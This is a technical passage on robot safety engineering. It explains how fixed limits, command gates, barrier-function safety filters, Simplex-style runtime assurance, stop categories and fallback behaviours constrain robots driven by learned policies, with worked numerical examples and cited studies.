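A fault detector gains control authority when its output reaches a component that can change the robot's commands. These components require different amounts of information. A fixed limit uses only the command and the robot's own joint measurements. A gate also requires rules and an estimate of the situation. A safety filter requires a model of how commands move the robot towards a hazard, and runtime assurance requires information about what a second controller could still achieve. Extra information allows a more precise intervention, but it comes from sensors and models that can be wrong.

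### Fixed limits

A fixed limit caps position, speed or torque whether or not anything has failed, so it needs no fault detection. Some robots that run learned policies lack even a fixed limit. According to *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026), OpenVLA's deployment script sends the policy's outputs to the motors without checking their size.

Gupta's own tool, SafeContract, gives each joint a lower bound, an upper bound and a maximum change per step. It processes every command in three stages:

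1. Clip the commanded position to the bounds.
2. Clamp the change since the previous position to the maximum.
3. Clip to the bounds again.

The third stage matters when the robot is already out of bounds. Suppose a joint may move between 0 and 100 mm, by at most 5 mm per step, and someone has pushed it to 110 mm. The policy outputs a target of 150 mm. The first clip reduces this to 100 mm, the clamp raises it to 105 mm to keep the step to 5 mm, and the second clip returns it to 100 mm. The final command is within bounds but moves the joint 10 mm in one step, twice the speed limit. When the two limits conflict, this order of operations enforces the position limit over the speed limit.

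SafeContract sets its bounds by conformal prediction, which is also used to set alarm thresholds. Gupta aimed for bounds that would contain 95% of normal actions, and they contained 97.9% of the actions in demonstrations held back for checking. The bounds were also 25% tighter than those set by the common rule of four standard deviations from the mean.

The speed limit for each joint is the 99th percentile of its movements in the demonstrations. On a robot with 14 joints, about 13% of normal steps would have at least one joint over its limit if the joints' fast movements were independent. Limits learned from demonstrations therefore alter some good commands. They also reflect what is usual for the task, which may differ from what is safe for a person nearby.

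Gupta tested SafeContract in simulation with three policies. It corrected 7,377 excessive speeds and logged the time, joint and size of each violation. Task success fell from 58% to 57% for one policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for another and from 62% to 56% for the third. None of the drops was statistically significant, but the third policy was tested in only 50 episodes per condition, too few to rule out a much larger loss.

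The guarantee covers only the size of the command. Without the limits, the third policy, ACT, failed 38% of its episodes, mostly because it took wrong actions that looked physically valid. Its speed violations predicted failure no better than chance. Gupta describes SafeContract as monitoring infrastructure and "not a safety guarantee".

For the pressing arm, a position limit 2 mm beyond the expected point of first contact would cap the force at 40 N at a stiffness of 20 N/mm, whatever the force sensor reads. But a bearing that sits 1 mm too high would raise the maximum to 60 N. The tool would meet a hand on top of the bearing much earlier, and the arm could crush the hand before reaching the limit.

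A torque limit works wherever the contact occurs. If the motors can push the tool with no more than 50 N, a frozen sensor reading cannot cause a steady force above 50 N on a bearing or a hand. A fast-moving arm could still exceed that briefly on impact. The motors need torque to lift the arm and its load, so the controller has to calculate how much of the torque goes into pushing. If it uses the wrong weight for the load, the limit will be too high or too low.

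### Command gates

A gate decides whether each proposed command may reach the controller. Or, who heads a company called STATE16 and wrote his review under its name, expresses the decision as

ρ = *G*(*a*, *s*, *C*, *e*)

where *a* is the proposed action, *s* the estimated state of the world, *C* the set of constraints and *e* the evidence about whether the estimate is reliable. The decision ρ has five possible values: authorise the action, modify it, block it, use a fallback, or escalate to a person. The evidence *e* is where a fault detector connects. The fault flag *z*, which the policy never receives, becomes an input to a component that can block the policy's command.

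Each constraint is a function *c*(*a*, *s*) that is zero or negative when the action is acceptable. Because the estimated state may be wrong, Or suggests checking every state in an uncertainty set *U* around it and authorising the action only if the worst case passes:

max *c*(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0, over all states *s* in *U* and all constraints in *C*

The warehouse robot, for example, needs 0.95 m to stop, including its safety margin. Suppose its map shows 1.0 m of clear floor, with a possible error of 0.2 m. The constraint is 0.95 m minus the clear distance, and a positive value fails. The best estimate gives −0.05 m and passes, but the worst case gives +0.15 m and fails, so the gate should slow the robot or block the command. If the range sensor stops updating, the uncertainty set must grow over time. Otherwise, the gate will keep authorising commands as if the sensor were working.

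Or's definition of a silent failure includes authorised actions that are unsafe and those that lack enough evidence to support them. A robot that drives on a frozen reading has therefore failed even if it hits nothing. This definition suits testing because it includes near misses that a count of collisions would leave out.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe a full pipeline for robots whose planning program calls named skills such as "grasp" or "navigate". It has seven stages:

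1. The planning program interprets the goal.
2. It proposes a skill, with parameters such as the target object.
3. The gate checks whether the robot may use that skill here and whether the parameters satisfy the rules.
4. The robot starts the approved skill.
5. A monitor checks its execution.
6. If the monitor detects a problem, the system pauses, stops, recovers or asks a person.
7. The system records the outcome and returns to planning.

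At stage 3 the gate can allow, modify, deny or escalate the request. For example, it might allow a grasp unchanged in simulation but reduce its force and speed when people share the workspace.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the gate, assuming the robot accepts commands only from the gate's output. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. On a real robot, most of the work is checking that the assumption holds, and an engineer has to trace every program, handheld control panel and remote connection that can command the motors.

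The gate can check every command and still misjudge some. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials, it blocked 490 unauthorised actions and let 17 through. Its average interception rate across the main experiment was 96.2%, compared with 59.5% for a simpler set of fixed rules.

Two other designs, which checked requests only before execution, also intercepted 96.2%. They detected none of the violations that began once the robot was moving, while the full pipeline detected 61.3%. The simulation decided at random whether each violation was detected, using preset probabilities that averaged 60%, so the 61.3% does not measure a real detector's performance. The comparison still illustrates a limit of one-time approval, because a gate that approved the bearing arm's stroke at the start would have done so before the sensor failed.

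The checks took less than a microsecond in the simulation, but Qin and colleagues expect messages in a real ROS 2 system to add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call. A more serious difficulty is that a VLA issues a continuous stream of movements, with no named skills to approve. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may not suit such policies, which would need a gate that checks the speed and workspace of each movement.

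### Safety filters and barrier functions

A gate that can only accept or reject will often stop a robot that merely needed to slow down. A safety filter instead calculates the acceptable command closest to the one the policy proposed. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In a simple form, the filter requires

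d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin *h* may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left.

If *h* is the distance *d* to a stationary obstacle and the robot approaches at speed *v*, the distance changes at the rate −*v*. Substituting gives −*v* ≥ −α*d*, or

*v* ≤ α*d*

With α = 2 per second and an obstacle 0.05 m away, the robot may approach at up to 0.10 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit follows *d*(*t*) = *d*₀e^(−α*t*), where *d*₀ is the starting distance, so it gets ever closer to the obstacle without reaching it.

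A larger α lets the robot stay fast for longer, but then it must brake harder. The deceleration needed is α²*d*. At 0.30 m, that is 1.2 m/s² for α = 2 and 4.8 m/s² for α = 4, which would be too much for the warehouse robot's brakes.

To choose the command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*policy‖²  subject to  d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here *u*policy is the velocity the policy outputs and *u* is the velocity the robot will execute. If the policy outputs 0.08 m/s towards an obstacle 5 cm away, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If it outputs 0.30 m/s, the filter reduces the command to 0.10 m/s. Sideways motion does not reduce the distance to the obstacle, so the filter does not change it. A robot arm needs a separate condition for each part that might hit something.

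The mathematics guarantees that a robot starting in the safe set stays there if the measured state is correct, the motors follow the commanded velocity, the updates are frequent enough, and at least one command satisfies all the conditions at once.

### When the filter's own sensor freezes

Suppose the obstacle is 0.05 m away, but the distance reading froze at 0.30 m. The filter now allows 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 m/s, six times the correct limit, and the robot could hit the obstacle in 0.08 seconds. The filter is on the command path and has full power over the speed, but it does not protect anyone when it relies on a faulty sensor.

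A designer can correct for this by assuming that the robot has been approaching at its maximum speed ever since the last reading:

*v* ≤ α(*d*measured − *v*max × age)

If the maximum speed is 0.60 m/s, the allowed speed falls to zero half a second after the reading freezes.

| Age of the 0.30 m reading | Distance the filter assumes | Allowed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.24 m | 0.48 m/s |
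| 0.25 s | 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0 m | 0 m/s |

A robot that starts at 0.30 m and follows this falling limit travels 0.15 m before it stops, leaving half the distance unused. The correction is one way to make Or's uncertainty set grow as a reading gets older. Like the timestamp check, it works only if the timestamp comes from the sensor itself.

Moving obstacles make the correction more restrictive. If a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap between them could close at 2.2 m/s, and the allowed speed reaches zero after 0.14 seconds. With a camera that delivers a new distance every 0.2 seconds, the robot would continually stop and start. The designer would need a faster sensor, a greater working distance or a slower robot.

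The same method works for force. Let *h* be the difference between a 30 N force limit and the contact force. At a stiffness of 20 N/mm, the pressing arm may then advance at

*v* ≤ α(30 − *F*) / 20 mm/s

With α = 2 and a reading frozen at zero, the filter lets the arm keep advancing at 3 mm/s, and the true force grows by 60 N/s, compared with 200 N/s without a filter. The force still passes any limit eventually. If the filter adds 60 N to the last reading for every second since it was taken, it stops the arm after half a second, at a true force of 15 N. The filter also slows the stroke when the sensor works, because it no longer lets the arm advance at 10 mm/s as it makes contact.

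### Tests of safety filters on VLAs

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured in simulation how much an outdated hazard position weakens a filter. Five virtual ellipsoids enclosed the gripper, wrist and forearm of a robot arm controlled by π0.5. The filter kept them away from a sixth ellipsoid around an object the robot was not supposed to touch. A run counted as a collision if the object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been.

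In one test the object moved up to 300 mm from its starting point at 50 mm/s. Collisions occurred in 45.99% of episodes without the filter, 30.29% when the filter used only the object's starting position and 22.44% when it tracked the object. The last two set-ups also differed in how they identified the object, so a second experiment that varied only how often the tracker updated gives a cleaner comparison. Collisions occurred in 22.76% to 24.84% of episodes when the tracker updated at least once a second and in 29.97% when it updated every four seconds, close to the 30.29% without tracking.

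Small errors in the object's stored position can remove most of the filter's benefit. In another test, Agarwal moved the object 50 mm from the stored position, and the filter kept only 27.6% of the reduction in collisions it had achieved with the object in the right place.

The filter could also find no acceptable command, for example when avoiding the object with the wrist would bring the forearm closer to it. In that case Agarwal's implementation logs the event and carries out the policy's original command, so the filter no longer controls what the robot does. Agarwal lists a safe fallback as future work.

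The 2025 paper *VLSA* introduced a filter that protects only the end of the robot's arm. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) retested that filter against their own, which covers the whole arm and any object it holds. Their filter maps the occupied space from sensor data and calculates a barrier function from the map, so nobody has to name the hazard in advance. The table gives the main results of both studies.

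| Test | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: with filter | Task success: no filter | Task success: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulated moving and stationary hazards | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, small physical arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, whole-arm filter, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, retest of the VLSA filter, simulation | 76.9% | 27.0% | 49.1% | 68.1% |

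The studies counted collisions differently, so their percentages are not comparable. In each study, the filters prevented most but not all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the rest partly to obstacles that the sensors never detected and to objects that slipped in the gripper. Their guarantee applies only if the map contains every obstacle and does not underestimate its size. When they left the held object out of the calculation, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

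Fewer collisions did not always mean more completed tasks. On the tasks that varied the target object, the whole-arm filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some failures occurred when the filter pushed the arm off its path and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented the arm from touching. A fixed policy receives no information about the filter's corrections until its next observation, and even then it may repeat the blocked movement.

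Applying the barrier condition while the policy is generating its actions can reduce this conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success with this approach, both better than a filter that corrects one action at a time. The approach requires access to the model's internal calculations, and a fault in the computer running the model can also disable the protection.

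Other work supports the value of current information. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) updates its constraints at every step. In scenes with moving obstacles, it had on average over 43% fewer collisions than a method that analysed the scene only once. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces explicit geometry with a learned filter that takes its constraint from a written instruction. That filter also reduced collisions, but with camera input they remained frequent on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. It performed better when it received the obstacles' exact positions instead.

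### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Whereas a filter corrects the policy's commands one by one, runtime assurance leaves them unchanged until the robot approaches a state from which it could no longer be made safe, then gives control to a different controller. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them.

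Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. At each check, the decision module switches to the simple controller if some command from the complex controller could take the robot out of *R* before the next check.

For the warehouse robot, the simple controller just brakes. The robot is in *R* if its clear distance is at least *v*²/(2*a*), its braking distance. Suppose the decision module checks every Δ seconds and the policy could accelerate the robot by up to *a*₊ in the meantime. The policy may keep control only if

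*d* − (*v*Δ + ½*a*₊Δ²) ≥ (*v* + *a*₊Δ)²/(2*a*)

The left side is the worst-case distance remaining at the next check, and the right side is the distance the robot would need to brake from its speed at that point. At 1.2 m/s, with a check every 0.05 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and braking at 1.6 m/s², the module has to switch to braking when about 0.55 m remains. Braking from 1.2 m/s takes only 0.45 m, so the other 0.10 m allows for the distance the robot could travel and the speed it could gain under the policy before the next check. A real design would add the brake delay and a safety margin.

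With this arrangement, nobody has to analyse the neural network, because the condition allows for the worst command the network could issue. The guarantee still depends on the decision module, the simple controller and the measurements they use. If the module and the controller both take the clear distance from the same frozen sensor, the switch will happen too late or not at all.

In the pressing arm, signalling and braking add about 12 N after the decision to stop. With a reliable force reading, the decision module could leave the policy in control until the force reached 128 N without exceeding the 140 N hand limit. With a frozen reading, the module cannot detect when the force reaches 128 N, so it has to switch to the simple controller as soon as the reading is too old. The simple controller also has to work without the failed sensor, so it cannot be another force controller.

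Runtime assurance has a longer history in aviation than in learned robotics. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function with monitors and a backup that engineers can verify more thoroughly than the function itself. Following the practice does not in itself certify an aircraft or a robot.

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it did so as soon as the robot was back inside *R*, the policy might immediately drive the robot to the edge again, and control would keep switching back and forth. Designers usually require a wider margin for returning control to the policy than for taking it away. After a sensor fault, the policy should not resume until the sensor works again.

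### Switching to a stronger policy

Josef Chen, of the company KAIKAKU, uses a similar switch for a different purpose, switching to a more capable policy when the current one seems likely to fail (Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, which is unrelated to the VLSA filter that some papers also call AEGIS). The usual controller is SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, and the stronger one is π0.5, which has about nine times as many.

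A small probe reads SmolVLA's internal activity at each step and estimates the risk that the episode will fail. If the risk passes a threshold, π0.5 takes over at the end of the current action chunk and keeps control for at least three chunks. SmolVLA gets control back once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold. The system does not switch during the first fifth of an episode, to avoid interventions based on weak evidence.

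Chen compared this with two controls that used π0.5 about as much but decided when to use it without the probe. Chen ran each method on 700 simulated episodes from the same starting positions. SmolVLA failed 646 of them on its own.

| Method | SmolVLA's failures recovered | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | 0% | 7.7% |
| Switching when the probe signals risk | 10.1% | 15.6% |
| Same amount of switching, timed without the probe | 4.6% | 9.6% |
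| Switching at random steps | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| π0.5 throughout | 31.9% | 36.0% |

The probe recovered roughly twice as many failures as either control, so its timing carried useful information. But the switches also spoiled 10 of the 54 episodes that SmolVLA would have completed alone, and π0.5 was active for 38% of the steps. Returning SmolVLA to an earlier point and letting it try again recovered more failures (15.5%). Both policies did much worse than in Chen's pilot, where SmolVLA succeeded in about 33% of episodes and π0.5 in about 95%, so the gains may differ in other settings.

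AEGIS raises task success but does not guarantee safety. Simplex switches from a complex controller to a simple one that engineers can verify, whereas AEGIS switches to a larger neural network with no known set of safe states. Both of AEGIS's policies may also depend on the same failed camera. In Suh and colleagues' tests, π0.5 often produced sustained force when the wrist image froze.

Timing is another obstacle, because waiting for a ten-action chunk to end can add 100 N to the pressing arm's force. The wait would be even longer for a fault early in the episode. Chen measured only task completion, so the results do not show whether switching changed how often collisions or excessive force occurred.

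### Combining the mechanisms

When a robot uses several of these mechanisms together, their order on the command path matters. Gupta recommends fixed limits as the innermost layer, so that they also cap the output of a safety filter. But limiting each direction of motion separately can undo the filter's corrections.

Suppose an obstacle is 5 cm away, diagonally ahead and to the right. The filter approves a command to move right at 0.3 m/s and backward at 0.3 m/s, which moves the robot past the obstacle without bringing it closer. A fixed limit then cuts the backward speed to 0.1 m/s. The robot now approaches the obstacle at 0.14 m/s, although the filter would allow only 0.10 m/s.

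Reducing both speeds to 0.1 m/s preserves the direction and avoids the problem. The speed limits can also be included in the filter's optimisation, so that it finds a command that satisfies all the constraints. Engineers should test the command that reaches the motors, because layers that work correctly on their own can still fail in combination.

For the pressing arm, the timestamp check should stop the motion directly, without waiting for a filter or a second policy to interpret the fault. A torque limit in the motor controller adds protection that does not depend on the force sensor or the check. The arm then stops at about 16 N if the check works, and its steady force is limited to 50 N if the check fails.

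## Choosing what the robot does instead

Blocking a command leaves open what the robot should do instead. When the timestamp check stops the pressing arm, the tool rests against the bearing with about 16 N of force. The bearing can withstand that force indefinitely, but if the tool has caught someone's hand, stopping the arm leaves the hand trapped.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a robot carrying a mug towards an area it may no longer enter. Blocking the motion leaves the robot holding the mug in the air. It can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach and the path to it is clear. Before proposing another action, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the task can continue. The original fault may also affect the fallback, because a camera image too old to show who is in the area is also too old to show where the table is.

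### Stop categories and drive functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the motor's power. IEC 61800-5-2 defines matching functions for the drive, the electronics that power the motor. The table follows the pairing in Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*.

| Category | What happens | Drive function | State afterwards |
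|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drive removes motor power immediately | Safe torque off (STO) | The motor cannot produce torque |
| 1 | The drive brakes the motor, then removes power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | The motor cannot produce torque |
| 2 | The drive brakes the motor and keeps the power on | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The motor holds its position in a safe operating stop (SOS) |

In a safe operating stop, the drive also checks that the motor stays within a set range, according to the engineering website Motion Control Tips.

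Category 0 can be the slowest way to stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes safe torque off as a way to prevent an unintended start, because a motor that is already turning coasts. Suppose a heavy slide moves at 1 m/s and friction slows it at 0.5 m/s². It coasts for 2 seconds and travels 1 m. If the drive brakes it at 5 m/s², it stops in 0.2 seconds and travels 0.1 m, but braking needs a working drive. STOBER's *Safety Functions* describes drives that monitor the braking, so they can detect an error before the motor stops.

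Cutting the power can also let a raised load fall. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) bases its examples on machines that are safe without power, and deals separately with loads that the machine has to hold up. Many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off. If a brake takes 50 ms to close, a load in free fall drops 12 mm in that time.

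A safeguard or monitor triggers a protective stop automatically, such as the stop for a frozen force reading. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, because the automatic safeguards have not dealt with the danger. According to Gao and colleagues, emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. IEC 60204-1 makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors that it is standing still. A protective stop can belong to any category, so its designer can choose the one that suits the robot.

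### Releasing a trapped hand

With the illustrative values used so far, the pressing arm advances 0.8 mm between touching something and coming to rest. That produces 16 N on the bearing and 60 N on the stiffer spring that represents a hand. Both forces remain after the arm stops. The 60 N is below the 140 N limit, but the person may be unable to pull free, and the closed brakes prevent anyone from pushing the arm away.

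Removing motor torque is the response that needs the least information, but it could make things worse. Suppose the arm has no brakes and, without motor support, would rest on the hand with the weight of 20 kg. The force on the hand would rise from 60 N to about 196 N, which is past its limit.

Reversing by 1 mm would remove the force completely. The arm doesn't need the force sensor for this, because its joint sensors still work and it can retrace the positions it has just passed through. Freeing the fingers might take 30 mm, which is riskier. At 10 mm/s the movement lasts three seconds, and in that time a colleague trying to help could reach behind the arm. If the gripper is still holding a jammed bearing, the arm might also drag the housing with it.

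Another option is to let the arm yield when someone pushes it, while the motors support its weight. The controller then needs an accurate value for the mass of the load. If that value is 2 kg too low, a net force of about 20 N pulls the arm down.

| Fallback | What it needs to know | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position under power | The arm's present position | A hand that stays clamped |
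| Brake, then remove power | That the drive and brakes work | A clamped hand, which may need someone to release the brakes |
| Remove torque immediately | Nothing about the surroundings | Anyone below the arm or its load |
| Back off | The recent path, and that it is still clear | People behind the arm; a part still in the gripper |
| Yield to a push | The weight of the arm and its load | A hand under an arm that sinks |
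| Put the load down | A suitable surface and a clear approach | The load, or a person near the surface |

For the pressing arm, a reasonable fallback is to stop, back off 1 mm and then apply the brakes. The short reversal eases the pressure on a trapped hand and moves the arm too little to create much new danger. Someone who can see the hand can then have the arm move farther back at low speed.

This choice is right only for a failed force sensor. If a joint sensor had failed, the arm could not retrace its path reliably, and braking would be safer. If the drive had failed, only the mechanical brakes would be left. Gao and colleagues call this a fallback ladder, an ordered list of responses from which the robot picks the best one that does not depend on the failed part.

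### When stopping is dangerous

A robot carrying hot coffee can cause a burn by stopping too hard. During steady braking, the coffee's surface slopes by *a*/*g*, the deceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. In a mug 8 cm wide, braking at 5 m/s² raises the coffee by 2 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 1 m/s² raises it by 0.4 cm. From 0.5 m/s, the gentler stop takes 12.5 cm instead of 2.5 cm. It is still better unless someone is standing within that distance.

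A suction gripper may drop a heavy object when the power fails, while a spring-closed gripper will keep hold of it. So the designer has to decide separately whether to cut the gripper's power along with the arm's.

A drone cannot safely switch off in the air. From 20 m it would fall for two seconds and hit the ground at about 20 m/s, ignoring air resistance. It can hover only while it has battery power and a position estimate. To land, it needs clear ground below.

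A vehicle that stops in traffic may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Pulling over is often better, but Cruise's car dragged a woman while doing so because its software had misjudged the collision. Even a small delivery robot can be in the way, as Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, a Romanian news report, shows. During an armed police operation in Arizona, a robot stayed where it was despite an order to leave, and the police had to change their plan for entering a house. Its owners said it had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting safely. Stopping removed the danger from the robot's own movements, but the design evidently made no allowance for people who needed it to move.

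### Robots that fall without power

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting power to its motors makes it collapse. Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, so locking the joints doesn't solve the problem.

A rough model gives the time available. Treat the robot as a rigid body tipping over one foot, with its centre of mass at height *l* above the ground. If it starts at rest, at a small angle θ₀ from its balance point, the angle grows as

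θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*l*))

For *l* = 0.9 m and a starting angle of 5 degrees, the robot tilts past 30 degrees after about 0.75 seconds. If it is 1.7 m tall with evenly spread weight, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The fall leaves little time for a person nearby to move away or for a remote operator to help.

A better fallback blocks the learned policy's commands but keeps the balance controller running. The robot puts its raised foot down, lowers itself into a crouch or onto a seat, and only then removes power. This works only if the battery, leg motors and tilt sensor still work. If one of them has failed, the robot may fall whatever the software does, so people also need to stay outside the area it could fall into.

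No international safety standard for these robots is in force yet. According to BSI, the British standards body, work on one began because existing standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of an industrial robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, does not cover industrial sites.

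The planned standard is ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its subject as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and consultation had begun. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so publication would come in about mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

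The draft does not cover robots in homes or other non-industrial settings, or robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is restricted or prohibited, so many public demonstrations of humanoids would be outside the draft's scope.

### The fall at the Beijing robot conference

One such demonstration went wrong at the 2026 World Robot Conference, scheduled for 19 to 23 August in Beijing (People's Daily Online, *From the stage to the shop floor*, 2026). According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), a humanoid's remote-control connection reportedly failed and the robot toppled onto its back. Its arms and legs thrashed while several engineers tried to restrain it, and they appeared to have trouble switching it off. A Mint columnist writes that they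 had to pin it down to switch it off.

The evidence is thin. The news accounts rely heavily on a video that spread online on 20 August and do not name the manufacturer. A web search found no statement from the company. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the movements to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the lost connection caused the fall or said whether the robot had an emergency stop within reach.

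A standing humanoid needs power to avoid falling, but one already on its back does not. Whatever caused the thrashing in the video, cutting power to a robot on the floor would end it and let people approach. The fallback for a lost connection therefore has to depend on the robot's posture, which the robot can measure without the remote link.

Robots also fall in demonstrations where no lost connection is reported. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October 2026. Unitree intends the robot for security and emergency rescue, where people may be much closer to it than an audience would be.

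### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a safe state, even if that ends its work. A fail-operational system keeps an essential function running after a fault, at least until it can stop safely. The pressing arm can be fail-safe because it can brake and stay where it is. A drone's lift and a humanoid's balance have to be fail-operational, although the delivery or the factory task can end immediately.

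A function that must keep working after a fault may need more equipment than one that can switch off. The corrected MCAS on the 737 MAX needs only two sensors because it switches off when they disagree. A balance controller has to keep working when its two tilt sensors disagree, so it needs a third to outvote the faulty one, or some other way to identify it.

The extra equipment only has to last until the robot reaches a safe state. Suppose a backup balance computer fails on average once every 10,000 hours. If the robot takes three seconds to sit down, the chance that the backup fails in that time is about 1 in 12 million. If a drone with the same backup needs five minutes to land, the chance is about 1 in 120,000. These figures assume that the main and backup computers fail independently. If both use the same battery, a battery fault could disable them together.

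Fail-operational design is expensive, and each part it adds can also fail. A designer can sometimes avoid the need for it by changing the robot. For example, a humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base can stay upright without power, so a simple stop may be safe.

### Deciding the exit in advance

The best fallback often changes during a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes this point about factory robots whose permission to act ends partway through a movement. An interruption can leave a physical action half-finished, which can create a new hazard or leave a damaged product. Engineers should therefore approve an exit state for each stage before the robot starts work.

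Some factories will already have suitable ways to interrupt a robot's task. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, distinguishes holding from stopping and aborting. ISA-88 provides similar structures for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether these options cover everything the robot can do.

Losing permission is different from having a fault. If a supervisor cancels an order while the arm is pressing a bearing, all its sensors still work and it could finish the stroke safely. But finishing is still unauthorised unless someone has approved it as an exit. A failed force sensor rules it out altogether. Possible exits for the bearing job are:

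| Stage | Order cancelled, sensors working | Force sensor failed |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the bearing | Return it to its tray | Stop and keep hold of it |
| Bearing half seated | Finish the stroke, then retreat | Stop, back off 1 mm and apply the brakes |
| Bearing seated, gripper opening | Finish opening, then retreat | Finish opening, then retreat |

The bottom row shows that finishing a movement can be more cautious than stopping immediately. A half-open gripper may still be caught on the bearing, and completing a movement of a few millimetres leaves the robot in a simpler position. If a hand could be in the gripper's path, the engineers would have to choose differently.

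### Handing over to a person

A person can serve as the fallback once the robot is in a state it can hold until the handover is complete. People are often too slow to bring it to that state, so an automatic response has to do so first. The pressing arm should stop and relieve the force, and a humanoid should sit or crouch. A drone can hover, but if it has ten minutes of battery left and needs three to land, it must start landing after seven minutes even if nobody has answered.

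The person also needs working equipment. An operator who sees only the frozen camera image has no better information than the policy. If the fault is a lost remote link, as reported in Beijing, a remote operator cannot take over.

Takeover is better suited to helping a robot finish its task. ThriftyDAgger describes a method in which a robot asks a person for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail. The robot takes back control when its proposed action agrees with the person's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second threshold. In a study, ten people supervised simulated robots inserting pegs while playing a memory-card game. The robots completed more of their tasks than with the next-best method, and people did better at the game than with the alternatives. The method estimates the risk of task failure, not injury, so a robot using it would still need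 separate protection for people.

### Starting again

A stop should usually latch, meaning it stays in force after its trigger has cleared. If a loose cable caused the frozen force reading, the signal might return for a second whenever the arm moved. Without a latch, the arm would start pressing again each time.

Automatic restart can be reasonable when nothing has failed. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to resume after certain monitored stops once defined conditions are met, such as a person having left the workspace. The sensor that detects the person still works, so its reading can be relied on for restarting, while a force sensor that has just failed does not provide the same assurance.

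After a fault, a person should reset the stop from a place where they can see that nobody is in danger. The reset should only permit motion, and a separate command should start it. Otherwise, someone clearing an error message could set the arm moving while a colleague's hand is still near the tool.

Frequent false stops encourage people to press the reset button without checking, and manual reset then gives little protection. The controller can block the reset until the sensor passes both the zero check used between parts and a test with a 1 kg weight. Hanging the weight from the tool should change the reading by 9.8 N. A sensor stuck at zero would pass the zero check but fail the weight test.

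Gao and colleagues distinguish restarting software from recovering the robot's physical situation. A saved plan may load correctly even though someone has moved the housing or removed the bearing, so the robot needs new observations before reusing the plan.

Continuing the interrupted stroke is probably a poor choice for the pressing arm. The half-seated bearing may have tilted, and Jo and colleagues found that the longer a joint fault lasted, the less likely policies were to finish a task, even after the fault was repaired. A technician can remove the part, inspect the housing and start a new stroke from a position the policy was trained on.

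## Keeping the stop function independent of the policy

A policy, its monitor and its stop function often run on one computer, so a single crash can disable all three. The pressing arm's timestamp check would no longer run, and even a well-chosen fallback would never start. Designers guard against this by letting the robot move only while it keeps receiving permission, and by making the parts that grant permission share as little as possible with the policy.

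### Permission instead of a stop message

A monitor can send a stop message when it detects a fault, and the robot keeps moving until the message arrives. Alternatively, the monitor can send permission to move at short intervals, and the motor controller stops the arm when permission does not arrive. Both designs behave the same way while everything works.

| What goes wrong | With a stop message | With renewed permission |
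|---|---|---|
| The monitor crashes | The arm keeps moving | The arm stops |
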